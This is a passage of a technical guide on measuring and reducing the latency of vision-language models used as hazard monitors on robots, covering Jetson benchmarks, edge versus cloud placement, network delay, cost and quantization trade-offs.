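The table lists measurements from 2025 and 2026 by people who do not work for the chip makers. Each request contained one image, and "prefill" includes encoding it. MAXN SUPER is the Orin Nano's fastest power mode.

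| Model and source | Computer and power mode | Precision and software | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B, Duan and colleagues | AGX Thor, 120 W | 4-bit, llama.cpp | One word | About 0.3 s prefill |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Duan and colleagues | AGX Thor, 120 W | 4-bit, llama.cpp | One word | 0.5–0.6 s prefill (from energy and power) |
| Gemma 3 4B, Duan and colleagues | AGX Thor, 120 W | 4-bit, llama.cpp | One word | 1.54 s prefill |
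| Qwen2-VL-2B, Liao and colleagues | Orin Nano Super, MAXN SUPER | 4-bit, llama.cpp | About 119 tokens | 5.58 s, of which 0.74 s prefill |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, Liao and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H accelerator | 4-bit weights, HailoRT | About 119 tokens | 9.72 s, of which 2.33 s prefill |
| SmolVLM-256M, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-Edge* | Orin-class Jetson, mode not stated | 4-bit, llama.cpp | Up to 12 tokens (an action) | 150.5 ms mean, 151.0 ms maximum |
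| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Chen (2025), in *Edge-VLA* | Orin NX 16 GB, 25 W | 16-bit, own server program | Up to 256 tokens | "Competitive" with larger GPU and cloud set-ups |

Liao and colleagues' results support the case for short answers. In their tests on the Orin Nano, a one-token request took about 0.08 s longer than prefill alone, so a one-token verdict would take roughly 0.8 s, compared with 5.58 s for an answer of typical length. If the robot takes each new image as soon as the last verdict arrives, the worst-case delay is about 1.6 s with the short answer, well within the 3.07 s deadline, but over 11 s with the long one.

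Qwen3-VL-8B on Thor is similar. Its energy per token suggests that it generates about 35 tokens a second, so a three-token verdict would take 0.6 to 0.7 s and a 100-token explanation nearly 3.5 s. These figures come from computers running nothing else, so both times would be longer on a working robot.

LiteVLA-Edge is the fastest system in the table, but it outputs a velocity command for the robot, not a judgment about the scene. A monitor with the same model and answer length would probably take about as long, but its speed would not show whether a model with 256 million parameters can tell wet cement from dry pavement. The memory bandwidth limit accounts for very little of the 150.5 ms. At 4 bits per weight and AGX Orin bandwidth, generating 12 tokens takes at least 8 ms. Nearly all of the time must therefore go on image encoding, prefill and software overhead, so compressing the weights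 further would hardly speed it up.

Williams and colleagues also don't make clear which computer they used. They name the AGX Orin in the text, but the smaller Orin NX in the results table and the description of the simulated test. They report 300 runs in one place and 30 in another, and they recommend documenting the power mode but don't give theirs. Readers can take the result as evidence that a very small model can run at 6 or 7 images a second on this class of computer, but they can't reproduce it exactly.

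Chen used Qwen2.5-VL-3B to direct a simulated robot arm, which succeeded in 93% of trials across 24 pick-and-place tasks. The model received a 640 × 480 image and returned one line of structured text with the pixel positions of the object and its target. A monitor could also return its verdict as one line of structured text. Chen set the output limit at 256 tokens because 128 had been too few for some answers. The Orin Nano Super has a memory bandwidth of 102 GB/s, so this 6 GB model could generate at most 17 tokens a second on it, and a 256-token answer would take at least 15 s. Chen's abstract calls the latency competitive, but the comparison set-ups ran larger models, so the comparison does not show that the model is fast enough for a robot that has to stop within 3 s.

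Older vendor figures provide another check on the 7-billion-parameter estimate. Jetson AI Lab, NVIDIA's tutorial site, timed the robot policy OpenVLA on an AGX Orin at 840 ms per action with 16-bit weights and 336 ms with 4-bit weights. Generating the seven tokens in each action takes at least 480 ms at 16 bits and 120 ms at 4 bits, which leaves at most 360 ms and 216 ms for the image, prefill and overhead. Quantization cut the weights to a quarter of their size but made the whole request only 2.5 times as fast.

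### Timing a monitor on the robot

The measurement has to reproduce the conditions in which the robot will work. The engineer should first record everything that can change the result: the computer, its power mode and clock settings, the model file, the image size, the number of input tokens, the output limit and the versions of all major software. The power mode needs particular care, and a robot that runs at 30 W to save its battery should be tested at 30 W. The AGX Orin has modes of 15, 30 and 50 W and an uncapped one, and *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) describes how the lower modes cut clock speeds and switch off processor cores.

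Software versions also affect inference time. NVIDIA claims that one vLLM release made Thor up to 3.5 times as fast with the same model and quantization. That is a vendor's best case, but a timing from last year's software may still be far off in either direction after an update, so the test is worth repeating each time.

**Timing should start at image capture.** The camera driver should stamp each image with its exposure time, and the software should carry that timestamp until the parser has a usable value. If the camera and computer have separate clocks, the engineer has to synchronise them first. A timer inside the inference program starts too late. For example, *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) starts timing when the input is already in GPU memory. That is reasonable for comparing two algorithms, but a robot keeps moving during the steps this timing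 omits.

The policy, cameras, mapping and logging should all run at their normal rates while the monitor is being timed. Liao and colleagues tested part of this effect by loading every core of the main processor with other work. Decoding on the Orin Nano's GPU slowed by 8%, while the model slowed by 42% when it ran on the main processor. A policy on the same GPU would compete with the monitor more directly than their test load did, so the real slowdown could be larger. The engineer should also time the policy with and without the monitor.

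On Thor, engineers can divide the GPU into partitions and reserve one for critical work, which NVIDIA says makes performance predictable. But the partitions still depend on memory shared across the whole board, so engineers need to run the monitor and the other program together to measure how well the reservation protects the monitor.

**Timing should start after the computer reaches its working temperature.** The first few requests are usually slow because the software is still loading and setting up, and most researchers discard them. Heat takes much longer to build up. In Liao and colleagues' 30-minute sessions, heat began to slow a Raspberry Pi running the model on its main processor after 14 to 17 minutes, and by the end it was decoding 24% more slowly. A ten-minute test would have missed this. The Orin Nano stayed below 65 °C in the same test, but it had a fan and the room was at about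 20 °C. For a delivery robot, the engineer should close the casing, test in the hottest weather the robot will work in, and start recording only when the temperature has stopped rising.

Latency comparisons between models should use a fixed output length, because otherwise they also reflect how much each model writes. Kubwimana and Huang found that their quantized models wrote fewer tokens than the originals, so part of the speed-up they report came from shorter answers. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by making the software ignore the model's end marker and forcing outputs of 1, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. An engineer can fit a straight line to timings at several lengths. The intercept is the fixed time per request and the slope is the time per token, and the engineer can use them to calculate the latency for any answer length.

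In service, the software should also enforce a limit on answer length, because an instruction to be brief is not enough. When Kubwimana and Huang prompted their largest model for at most 128 words without enforcing the limit, it generated four times as many tokens as with a hard cut-off. But a hard limit can cut off an answer before it reaches the point. On Liao and colleagues' 25 gradable questions, accuracy on the Orin Nano was 64% with a limit of 256 tokens and 32% with a limit of 32. This is another reason to ask for the verdict first, so that the limit removes only explanation.

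NVIDIA's Jetson AI Lab tutorial *Understanding VLMs* (2026) has readers run an 8-billion-parameter VLM on Thor and suggests the prompt "Any hazards? Answer ALERT or SAFE", but it gives no timings. It also turns on prefix caching, which stores the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for the next request. This helps when the written instruction stays the same, but a test that sends the same picture repeatedly may then skip most of prefill. Duan et al. and Liao et al. both turned caching off for their llama.cpp tests. An engineer can instead leave it on and send a new image with every request, as the robot would.

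**Latency results should include the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum.** The median describes a typical request, but how often the robot gets its verdict too late depends on the slowest requests. A monitor that gives one verdict a second produces 3,600 an hour, and 36 of those take longer than the 99th percentile. The test needs enough requests to measure that percentile, which depends on only one or two values in a sample of 100. If 300 independent requests include no slow ones, the true share of slow requests could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Later requests can also take longer than the measured maximum, so the robot still needs a rule for handling those delays.

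The engineer then uses the maximum latency, not the median, to check the monitor against the deadline.

The test should also record how old each image is when its processing begins. If the camera delivers an image every 0.5 s and the model needs 0.6 s for each, a queue builds up. After one minute, the newest image waits behind 20 others and its result arrives 12 s after capture, although the model still takes only 0.6 s per image. The monitor should discard older waiting images and always process the newest.

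### Errors to look for in published timings

Many headline speeds come from desktop or data-centre hardware. *TurboVLA* (2026), for example, reports 31.2 ms per inference for a robot policy on an RTX 4090 desktop card. The name of the GPU usually shows which kind of hardware was used, but it may appear only in an appendix or a table. Williams and colleagues' text describes a rival system, EdgeVLA, as designed for Jetson computers and running at 10 to 15 images a second, but their comparison table lists its test hardware as an A100, a data-centre GPU.

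The difference can be large even when the robot computer is nominally just as powerful. The policy in the lunar rover paper has a theoretical minimum inference time of 108 ms on an RTX 5090 and 340 ms on Thor, because Thor's memory is much slower. The measured median on the RTX 5090 was 225 ms, about twice the minimum. If the time on Thor exceeded its minimum by the same factor, the policy would take about 0.7 s.

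Another common error is to present throughput as latency. Throughput is the number of requests a computer finishes per second, and processing many requests together can raise it. Kubwimana and Huang's smallest model finished a set of questions about 11 times as fast when it worked on 30 at once, but each answer came out at half the speed, which matters more to a robot with one camera because it is waiting for one answer. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* give both measures for an older 6-billion-parameter language model on the AGX Orin. The Orin completes 0.15 samples a second, or one every 6.7 s, but a single request takes 10.2 s. Any figure in samples or frames per second is suspect if it comes without a latency, and so is any figure measured with a batch size above one.

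A mean reported without percentiles can hide the slowest requests, which matter most. Suppose 95 of 100 verdicts take 0.5 s and the other five take 4 s because the model adds an explanation. The mean is only 0.68 s, but one verdict in twenty misses the example robot's deadline. Varying answer length is the most likely cause of such delays, so a paper that reports only a mean and doesn't fix that length deserves the most doubt. The very narrow range in LiteVLA-Edge, 150.4 to 151.0 ms, is what one would expect from a short, capped output on a computer running nothing else.

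Tests on an idle processor are harder to spot because careful researchers create these conditions on purpose. *LoopQ* reports that its Thor measurements used locked clock speeds and a stopped desktop. Duan and colleagues let the computer cool for 10 s after each test condition. These precautions make results repeatable, which is right for comparing models, but they give a best case for a robot. The usual signs are phrases such as "fixed clocks", "cooldown" and "headless" in a methods section, and no mention of other programs running.

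A set-up fault on the engineer's own robot can be worse than any of these. When Duan and colleagues forced Gemma's vision encoder to run on Thor's main processor instead of its GPU, prefill time rose from 1.54 s to 56.9 s. The system still returns correct verdicts in this state, so an accuracy test would not reveal the fault. The signs of it are prefill times many times longer than published ones, together with a busy main processor and a nearly idle GPU.

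## Choosing between the robot, a nearby server and the cloud

A model that is too slow on the robot's computer may meet the 3.07 s deadline on a faster computer elsewhere. The robot then has to send images and receive verdicts over a network, so moving the model helps only if the faster processor saves more time than the network adds.

### The steps of a remote request

The Next Web gives a formula that adds up the steps of a request to a cloud model. It leaves out the wait for a free processor, which matters when several robots share a server. With that wait included, the sum is:

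Remote latency = capture + compression + upload + queueing + inference + reply

Compression is quick. In *OpenGlass* (2026), a system for smart glasses, a host computer took about 15 ms to resize an image, compress it and pack it into a request.

Upload time is the image size divided by the uplink speed, plus the travel time to the server. The robot in *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026) sent images of about 300 kilobytes, or 2.4 megabits. Each would take 0.24 s to send at 10 Mbit/s and 0.05 s at 50 Mbit/s. Adding an image made requests take about 0.4 s longer with Mistral's models and 1.5 s longer with GPT-4o mini. The upload probably explains only part of this, because the models also had to process the image.

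A request may have to queue at the server. If ten robots each send an image at the same moment to a server that processes one image at a time and spends 0.5 s on each, the last robot waits 4.5 s before the model starts on its image. The reply adds much less delay, since a one-word verdict is only a few bytes and takes little more than the travel time.

Using a nearby server instead of the cloud shortens the travel time of the upload and the reply. The radio link between the robot and an access point or mobile mast still adds the same delay, and compressing the image takes just as long. Inference may take longer, because a server in a warehouse often has a smaller GPU than one in a data centre. Queueing time depends on how many robots share the server, and an operator who owns the server can limit that number.

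Network travel time is usually a fraction of a second. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a network delay of about 161 ms for a robot arm with a remote policy. The Next Web gives a round-trip time of roughly 30 ms for one cloud set-up with a fast wired link, but says 100 to 300 ms is common in real deployments. In *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), an arm in Minnesota received responses from a policy in New York within 0.8 to 0.9 s, including inference time.

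Moving a model to a faster processor off the robot can save little time. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) timed robot workloads on onboard, edge and cloud GPUs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 1.22 s to produce a 32-token answer on a data-centre A100, and their comparison with NVIDIA's Thor implies about 1.67 s for the same request onboard. The A100 is therefore faster overall only if compression, upload, queueing and reply take less than 0.45 s in total. Sending a 300-kilobyte image at 10 Mbit/s, with the delays from OpenGlass and vla.cpp, would take about 0.42 s, nearly all of the time saved.

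Offloading saves more time for robots with older computers. The policy π0.5 took about 60 ms to produce each set of actions on the A100, 144 ms on Thor and 440 ms on the older Jetson AGX Orin.

A shared GPU can serve more robots if it processes their requests together. The A100 finished four Qwen requests in 1.37 s, only 12% longer than one request took. If every robot sends an image every 5 s, the GPU could serve four robots one request at a time, or about 14 in batches of four. But the images won't all arrive at once, and the first in each batch has to wait for the others.

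Other programs on the same GPU can cause longer delays. When π0.5 shared the A100 with mapping software, its latency rose by 75% with default scheduling and by 230% when both programs ran at once without limits. Reserving 90% of the GPU's processing units for π0.5 kept the increase to 3%, but the mapping software then took 261% longer to process each frame. A monitor with a deadline needs a similar reservation.

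A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, breaks down the latency of two robot policies running on a remote GPU cluster. It finds that the bottleneck can shift between the network and the GPU, depending on how the software crops the images and joins one set of actions to the next. An engineer should therefore record a timestamp at every step before paying for a faster GPU or a better network, and measure again after each change. The thesis concerns policies, but a monitor's images go through the same steps.

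### A humanoid robot with an edge server and a cloud service

Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, compared a nearby server with the cloud using a Unitree G1 humanoid robot at the University of Leeds. The robot streamed video to an edge server of a kind that mobile operators can install alongside their radio equipment. The server had an NVIDIA L4 GPU with 24 GB of memory and ran the VLM Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which the researchers quantized to 4 bits and limited to 50 output tokens. For the cloud tests, they sent the same prompts to the same model on NVIDIA's NIM service.

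Researchers collected 200 questions and answers about scenes in their laboratory, some cluttered or dimly lit. Topics included whether people were present, what a gesture meant and how the robot should move around people. The time from capturing a frame to receiving the full answer was 1,600 ms with the edge server and 1,685 ms with the cloud service, a difference of 5%. With the edge server, generating text took over 85% of that time (more than 1,360 ms), leaving less than 240 ms for everything else, including the network.

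The 5% difference does not isolate the effect of the network, because Ahmad and colleagues don't say which GPU the cloud service used or at what precision it ran the model. If its GPU was faster than the L4, the network may have added more than 85 ms. If the service ran the model at 16 bits or made requests queue, the network may have added less. The edge model was also slightly more accurate. Moving a model doesn't change its accuracy, so either the two versions differed or the gap was due to chance.

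They also ran a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the edge server. It answered in under a second, less than half the cloud model's time, and got 77% of the laboratory questions right. On Robo2VLM, a public set of questions about robots handling objects, it scored 28%, compared with 41% for Llama. The small model did well at detecting people and following instructions but was weaker on spatial relations and social navigation, which are closer to what a safety monitor has to judge.

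Changing the model saved at least 750 ms on the same server, about nine times the difference between edge and cloud. If the example robot takes each new image when the last answer arrives, its worst-case delay with Llama is 3.2 s at the edge and 3.4 s in the cloud, and both miss the 3.07 s deadline. With a one-word verdict, both would probably be well within the deadline, because most of the delay comes from generating text.

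### Response times of large cloud models

Many of the most capable models are available only through the cloud, and several recent papers report how long these models take to respond to robots. In *DrivingBench* (2026), models controlled a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving while the models reasoned. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), OpenAI's Astra controlled a simulated robot from camera images, with touch data in some runs. *LocalNav* (2026) gives times for 475 navigation queries to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) compares models that choose where a drone should make a sudden landing. The times for OpenGlass's models were measured on images already stored on disk, so they leave out camera and Wi-Fi delays.

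| Model | Task and source | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | Smart glasses, OpenGlass | 0.6 s to the first token |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drone landing, *Drones that Think on their Feet* | 3.8 s mean |
| Astra | Driving, DrivingBench | 4.9 s median |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Smart glasses, OpenGlass | 5.4 s to the first token |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Robot navigation, LocalNav | 9.5 s median, 10.9 s mean |
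| Astra, camera images only | Simulated manipulation, *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* | 15.4 s median, 46.3 s 90th percentile |
| Fable | Driving, DrivingBench | 22.2 s median |
| GPT-5 | Drone landing, *Drones that Think on their Feet* | 25.8 s mean |

Only Qwen-VL-Max is fast enough for the example robot. In OpenGlass, capturing an image and sending it over Wi-Fi took another 401 ms and packing took 15 ms, so a verdict given in the first token would arrive after about 1.03 s. The other models would miss the deadline even with no network delay.

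These times are probably longer than a monitor would need, because most of the tasks required a plan or a command, while a monitor can use a one-word answer. Astra took three times as long in one task as in the other, so an engineer has to time the model on the monitor's own prompt. A moving robot also acts on old images while it waits for a response. In DrivingBench, the car travelled a median of about 4 m between the last frame Astra received and the moment the car accepted Astra's command.

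A nearby server is not always faster than the cloud. In the drone tests, a copy of InternVL 2.5 on the local network took 8.6 s on average, more than twice as long as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the cloud. An onboard model can also compete with the slower cloud models on speed. LocalNav estimates that an AGX Orin could generate roughly 400 tokens in the 10 s that a query to Gemini 3.1 Pro takes, which is far more than a verdict needs.

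*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a patrol robot that took an image every 5 s and used remote services to caption and classify it, which reduced the load on its Raspberry Pi. Alerts arrived 2.5 to 25.2 s after capture, 84% of them within 14 s. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these times are out of date. But the researchers also noticed that when latency was high, the classification usually arrived after the robot had already acted, and any model that slow would have the same problem.

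The Next Web decides whether a remote model is fast enough by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to its latency and checking that the total fits the time available. This test can be too optimistic for cloud models, because their slowest responses are much slower than the rest. Astra's 90th-percentile latency in the manipulation task was three times its median. The maximum measured latency is a safer figure for both cloud and onboard models.

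### Wireless delay on a moving robot

According to *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (2025), some 5G clients exchanged data with a content network in as little as 6 ms, and the 5th percentile delay was 15 to 22 ms. These are best-case figures, but a safety monitor depends on the slow end of the range, where movement and other traffic matter more.

*TARMM* (2026) reports measurements in a university building with 5G and dense Wi-Fi 6 coverage, both under very light traffic. The 99th percentile of the 5G round-trip time rose from 40 ms to 124 ms when the device moved, partly because packets queue or get lost during handover, the switch from one radio cell to the next. Wi-Fi was worse, with a large fraction of round trips above 200 ms.

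*Wi-Fi Rate Adaptation for Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (2025) reports much shorter delays. The 99th-percentile delay reached 9.6 ms when an interfering device was within range of both the moving equipment and the access point. It exceeded 25 ms when the equipment could not detect the interfering device and so could not avoid transmitting at the same time. Delay also increased with speed when the equipment was far from the access point.

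Traffic from other robots adds to the delay. Pohland and colleagues recorded the data their robot sent to a server at about 50 Mbit/s, then replayed it from several Wi-Fi clients at once. The average round-trip time for another, idle client rose from a few milliseconds to nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms. This happened even though they had configured the network for low latency and made sure that no neighbouring access points interfered.

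The example robot moves only 0.19 m in 124 ms, so a monitor with a budget of about 3 s can tolerate delays of this size. A policy can tolerate much less delay. When Pohland and colleagues added random network delay averaging 10 ms each way, the success rate of π0.5 on an edge computer fell from 80% to 70%. They ran each of their onboard tests 20 times, so this drop may be a difference of only two attempts.

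Round-trip tests can underestimate the delay for images, because they usually send one small packet at a time. A 300-kilobyte image needs about 200 packets, and the server can't process it until the last one arrives. If 1% of packets were slow, independently of each other, 87% of images would contain at least one slow packet. In practice slow packets come in clusters, so the share would be lower, but the engineer should still time whole images along the robot's real route. Losing the link completely is a more serious problem than any of these delays.

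A monitor needs little bandwidth if it sends only snapshots. Sending one 300-kilobyte image every 5 seconds requires about 0.5 Mbit/s, and sending two images per second requires 4.8 Mbit/s. The three lossless video streams that Pohland and colleagues sent to π0.5 required about 100 Mbit/s. Lossy compression, which discards some detail, reduced this to 12 or 6.5 Mbit/s, but the robot then completed its task less often.

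Shrinking images can also cause the model to miss objects. In the same study, mapping software that received images at half the width and height found only 85% of the objects it had found at full size. Recall tests for a remote monitor should therefore use images compressed the same way they will be for upload.

### Avride's cloud monitor and Sunday's home robot

Avride monitors its delivery robots with a VLM in the cloud and a remote human assistant. According to Nefedov, each robot sends a snapshot every few seconds, after blurring faces and number plates. The VLM describes the scene and checks it against a detailed prompt that lists unusual or sensitive situations. If it assigns a critical tag, the system alerts the assistant, who looks at the live video and makes sure the robot keeps clear of a restricted area or gives way to emergency workers. The VLM never steers the robot, because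 Avride considers the latency and the dependence on a connection unsafe for steering.

Avride developed the monitor from a tool for collecting training data. Storing all the video from hundreds of robots would have been expensive, so Avride used cloud VLMs to pick out rare scenes worth keeping. Nefedov argues that a large cloud model is better at interpreting a whole scene, for example at telling an active crime scene from a police officer walking home. The cloud also lets Avride switch between providers as new models appear, but each switch changes the monitor, so the company would have to measure recall and false alarms again.

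Avride plans to move the monitor onto the robot once VLMs are smaller and robot computers are more powerful, so that it no longer depends on the network. All of this is the company's own account, given by Nefedov, its head of autonomous delivery. He calls the pipeline exceptionally accurate but gives no recall, false-alarm rate or response time.

This design works only for hazards that can be recognised from far away. Suppose the robot sends a snapshot every 5 s, the verdict takes 1.7 s, the assistant needs 10 s to look and react, and the brakes take 0.1 s. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would have to recognise the hazard from about 26 m away to stop with a margin of 0.5 m. It may be able to recognise a street full of fire engines from that distance, but it can recognise the wet cement only from 6 m.

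Sunday, a maker of home robots, may have made the opposite choice. According to a second-hand account from July 2026, the company chose to run its policy onboard because of jitter (variation in network delay) on home Wi-Fi. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the policy folded laundry successfully in 99.1% of 785 attempts in unfamiliar surroundings, but it does not mention Wi-Fi or say where the model runs.

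Analysts at SemiAnalysis think that smaller companies such as Sunday may start with models that fit on a robot's computer because their first robots work in narrow, controllable settings. They expect NVIDIA and Google DeepMind to favour the cloud for demanding reasoning and keep a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. Google DeepMind has also developed a version of its Gemini Robotics policy that runs entirely on the robot, which it described in June 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

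These companies were choosing where to run a policy, which has to produce outputs much more often than a monitor does. Jitter that makes an arm jerk may not matter for a monitor that produces one verdict per second.

### Power, cost and the choice of placement

Running the model onboard drains the robot's battery faster. Pohland and colleagues' Stretch 3 robot has a 216 Wh battery, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 W. With a 6 W Raspberry Pi that only transmits data, the battery would last 6 hours. With an onboard computer that averaged 60 W, it would last 2.4 hours. The effect would be smaller on a robot that already has a powerful computer for driving, because the monitor would add only its own power use.

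The robot may also run short of memory. Even without a monitor, the operating system and the mapping, planning, navigation and arm-control programs in their tests needed at least 50 GB, more than a 32 GB Orin has.

The cost of a cloud monitor depends on how often it runs. The evaluation of Astra in the manipulation study used 336 million tokens and cost 7,505 yuan, or about 22 yuan per million tokens. At that price, a monitor that used 1,500 tokens per request and sent a snapshot every 5 s would cost about 24 yuan an hour, or roughly $3.50 at 7 yuan to the dollar. Two snapshots a second would cost ten times as much. These estimates are rough because providers charge different prices for input and output tokens. A smaller cloud model should be much cheaper.

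An onboard computer costs the same no matter how often the monitor runs. If it cost $3,000 and lasted 6,000 working hours, it would cost $0.50 an hour. A $15,000 server that served ten robots for 15,000 hours would cost $0.10 per robot-hour, plus maintenance. The table uses these illustrative prices.

| | Onboard | Nearby server | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No network delay, but slower inference | Short travel time; queueing needs a limit | Fast models can answer in about 1 s; large reasoning models may take 10 s or more |
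| Model size needed | Must fit in the memory that other programs leave free | Must fit on the server's GPU, such as an 11B model at 4 bits on an L4 | Can be the largest available |
| Power on the robot | Highest | Compression and radio only | Compression and radio only |
| Bandwidth | None for verdicts | 0.5 to 4.8 Mbit/s per robot on the local network | The same, over the internet |
| Privacy | Images can stay on the robot | Images can stay on site if the operator owns the server | Images leave the site, so the robot should blur them first |
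| Cost per robot-hour | About $0.50 | About $0.10 plus maintenance | About $3.50 to $35 with Astra |
| Access to a human | Needs a separate link to call someone | Can alert staff on site | Can alert remote staff, who also need live video |

The case for running the monitor onboard is strongest when the robot must stop for a hazard even without a connection. The engineer can also test the monitor's timing properly, because outside traffic doesn't affect it. However, the model has to be small, and the engineer must show that it can still recognise the hazard.

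A nearby server makes the most sense for a fleet on one site, such as a warehouse. The fleet's operator controls the wireless network and the number of robots on each GPU, and can run a larger model without draining the robots' batteries or sending images off site. It is less practical for a delivery robot that crosses a city, unless a mobile network operator provides servers along the route.

The cloud is best for rare, complicated scenes that a large model can recognise from far away and a person will have to judge anyway. For the example robot, that could include an emergency at the end of the street. Over a good connection, a fast cloud model could also give a verdict on the wet cement within the required time of about 3 s, but the robot would be unprotected whenever the connection failed. An onboard monitor is therefore better for the cement, provided a model that fits on the robot can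 recognise it from 6 m away.

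## Quantizing and trimming a monitor, and checking what it stops seeing

An onboard monitor has to fit in the robot's memory and assess the wet cement within about 3 s. Storing the model's weights with fewer bits can help with both, and shortening its input and output can save more time. Either change can make the model miss hazards it used to flag, even if its score on standard tests stays the same, so engineers have to measure recall again after each one.

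### Quantization in a small example

Suppose a model contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and −0.04. At 16 bits each, they take up 64 bits. Storing them as 4-bit integers from −7 to 7 takes four steps:

1. Divide the largest weight, ignoring signs, by 7. The result, 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, is the scale.
2. Divide every weight by the scale, which gives 7, −3.2, 1.1 and −0.4.
3. Round to the nearest integers, 7, −3, 1 and 0, and store them with the scale.
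4. When the model runs, multiply the integers by the scale. The weights are now 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00.

A neural network multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the products. If the inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 5, the original weights give a sum of −0.03 and the 4-bit weights give 0.20. If the verdict depended on the sign of this sum, 4-bit quantization would reverse it. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127, the scale is about 0.0055 and the sum is −0.02, so the sign stays the same. A real verdict depends on billions of weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel out, but the quantized model can still label a scene "normal" when the original model only just judged it dangerous.

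One very large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the others. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would round to zero. Most 4-bit formats limit this problem by giving each small group of weights its own scale.

| Format | Values it can store | How the GPU uses it |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 or FP16 | 16-bit floating-point numbers, the usual unquantized formats | Multiplies them directly |
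| INT8 | 256 evenly spaced values | Can multiply them directly, if the software supports it |
| NF4 | 16 values, closer together near zero, where most trained weights lie | Converts them to 16 bits first |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating-point numbers, with one scale for every 16 | Multiplies them directly on recent NVIDIA chips such as Thor, but not on Orin |

NF4 and NVFP4 both use 4 bits, but they round weights to different values and run on different circuits, so a test of one is weak evidence of the other's speed or recall.

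### Why fewer bits can run slower

The time it takes to fetch weights from memory limits decoding speed, and smaller weights take less time to fetch. But a GPU that can't multiply numbers in the stored format has to convert them first, and this conversion, called dequantization, can take more time than the smaller weights save.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, measured how quantization affects memory use and speed on two Jetson Orin computers. They quantized one part of each model at a time with BitsAndBytes, a widely used library. On the AGX Orin, storing Qwen3-VL-2B's language model at 4 bits cut peak memory from 4.06 to 2.13 GB but raised the time per token from 136 to 212 ms. Across the three models for which they report both figures, memory fell by 22 to 48% and the time per token rose by 10 to 56%.

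Quantizing PaliGemma2's vision encoder to INT8 increased its time per image on the AGX Orin from 98.5 ms to 459 ms. This would delay a monitor that answers in one word more than slower decoding would, because the monitor encodes a whole image to produce that word.

The same library is slow on a data-centre GPU. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) timed three VLMs with about 8 billion parameters on an A100. INT8 made them 43 to 280% slower than FP16, and NF4 2 to 70% slower. Even with NVIDIA's own inference software, speed can depend on how the engineer sets up the quantization. For a small traffic-sign detector on the AGX Orin, *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports 2.79 ms at FP16 and 3.91 ms at INT8 when the conversion steps are written into the model file. INT8 was faster only when the software was given the number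 ranges separately and could place the conversion steps itself.

Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences in *EdgeVLN*. They ran StreamVLN, an 8-billion-parameter model that follows directions in everyday language through a building, on an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. They measured success in 1,839 simulated episodes and timed the model on the Orin by replaying 89 images from a real drive. They ran IQ4_NL, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, in llama.cpp, and INT4 and NF4 in PyTorch, a general machine-learning framework.

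| Weight format | Episodes completed | Peak memory | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 57.69% | 14.99 GB, with the rest read from storage | 13.98 s |
| INT8 | 57.04% | 15.98 GB | Ran out of memory after 8 steps |
| INT4 | 57.48% | 15.85 GB | 21.21 s |
| NF4 | 57.15% | 14.70 GB | 1.06 s |
| IQ4_NL | 57.31% | 11.35 GB | 0.67 s |
| INT2 | 46.00% | 16.03 GB | 21.81 s |

The model completed nearly as many episodes in all three 4-bit formats as in BF16, but INT4 took about 32 times as long per step as IQ4_NL. The 2-bit version was slow and clearly worse at the task. Jonna and colleagues quantized only the feed-forward layers, which hold 5.7 of the model's 8 billion parameters, and kept the vision encoder and attention layers at 16 bits. Their success rates therefore don't show how well the model would perform if all of it were quantized.

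The mean of 0.67 s per image is too optimistic for a monitor. The model plans four actions at a time, so it ran on only 24 of the 89 images, taking about 2.49 s each time. A monitor has to run the model for every verdict. If each verdict took as long as one of these plans, and the robot captured each new image when the previous verdict arrived, the worst-case delay would be about 5 s, well over the example robot's deadline. A one-word verdict should be quicker than a plan, but the engineer would have to time it.

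### What each kind of trimming shortens

The engineer can also reduce the work in one stage of inference, but this helps only if that stage takes up much of the total time.

| Change | Stage it shortens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | Decoding | The model has less room to reason before its verdict |
| Shorter instruction | Prefill | Verdicts change, or the parser can't read them |
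| Fewer image tokens | Prefill | The removed tokens contained the hazard |
| Lower resolution | Image encoding and prefill | Small or distant hazards disappear |
| Faster attention | Image encoding and prefill | Little, if the method computes the same result |
| Speculative decoding | Decoding | It saves almost nothing on a one-word verdict |

*AVA-VLM* (2026) describes a construction-site monitor that needs only 30.6% of the usual image tokens to find workers without protective equipment. Part of the time this saves can be lost if the monitor generates a long answer that spells out its reasoning.

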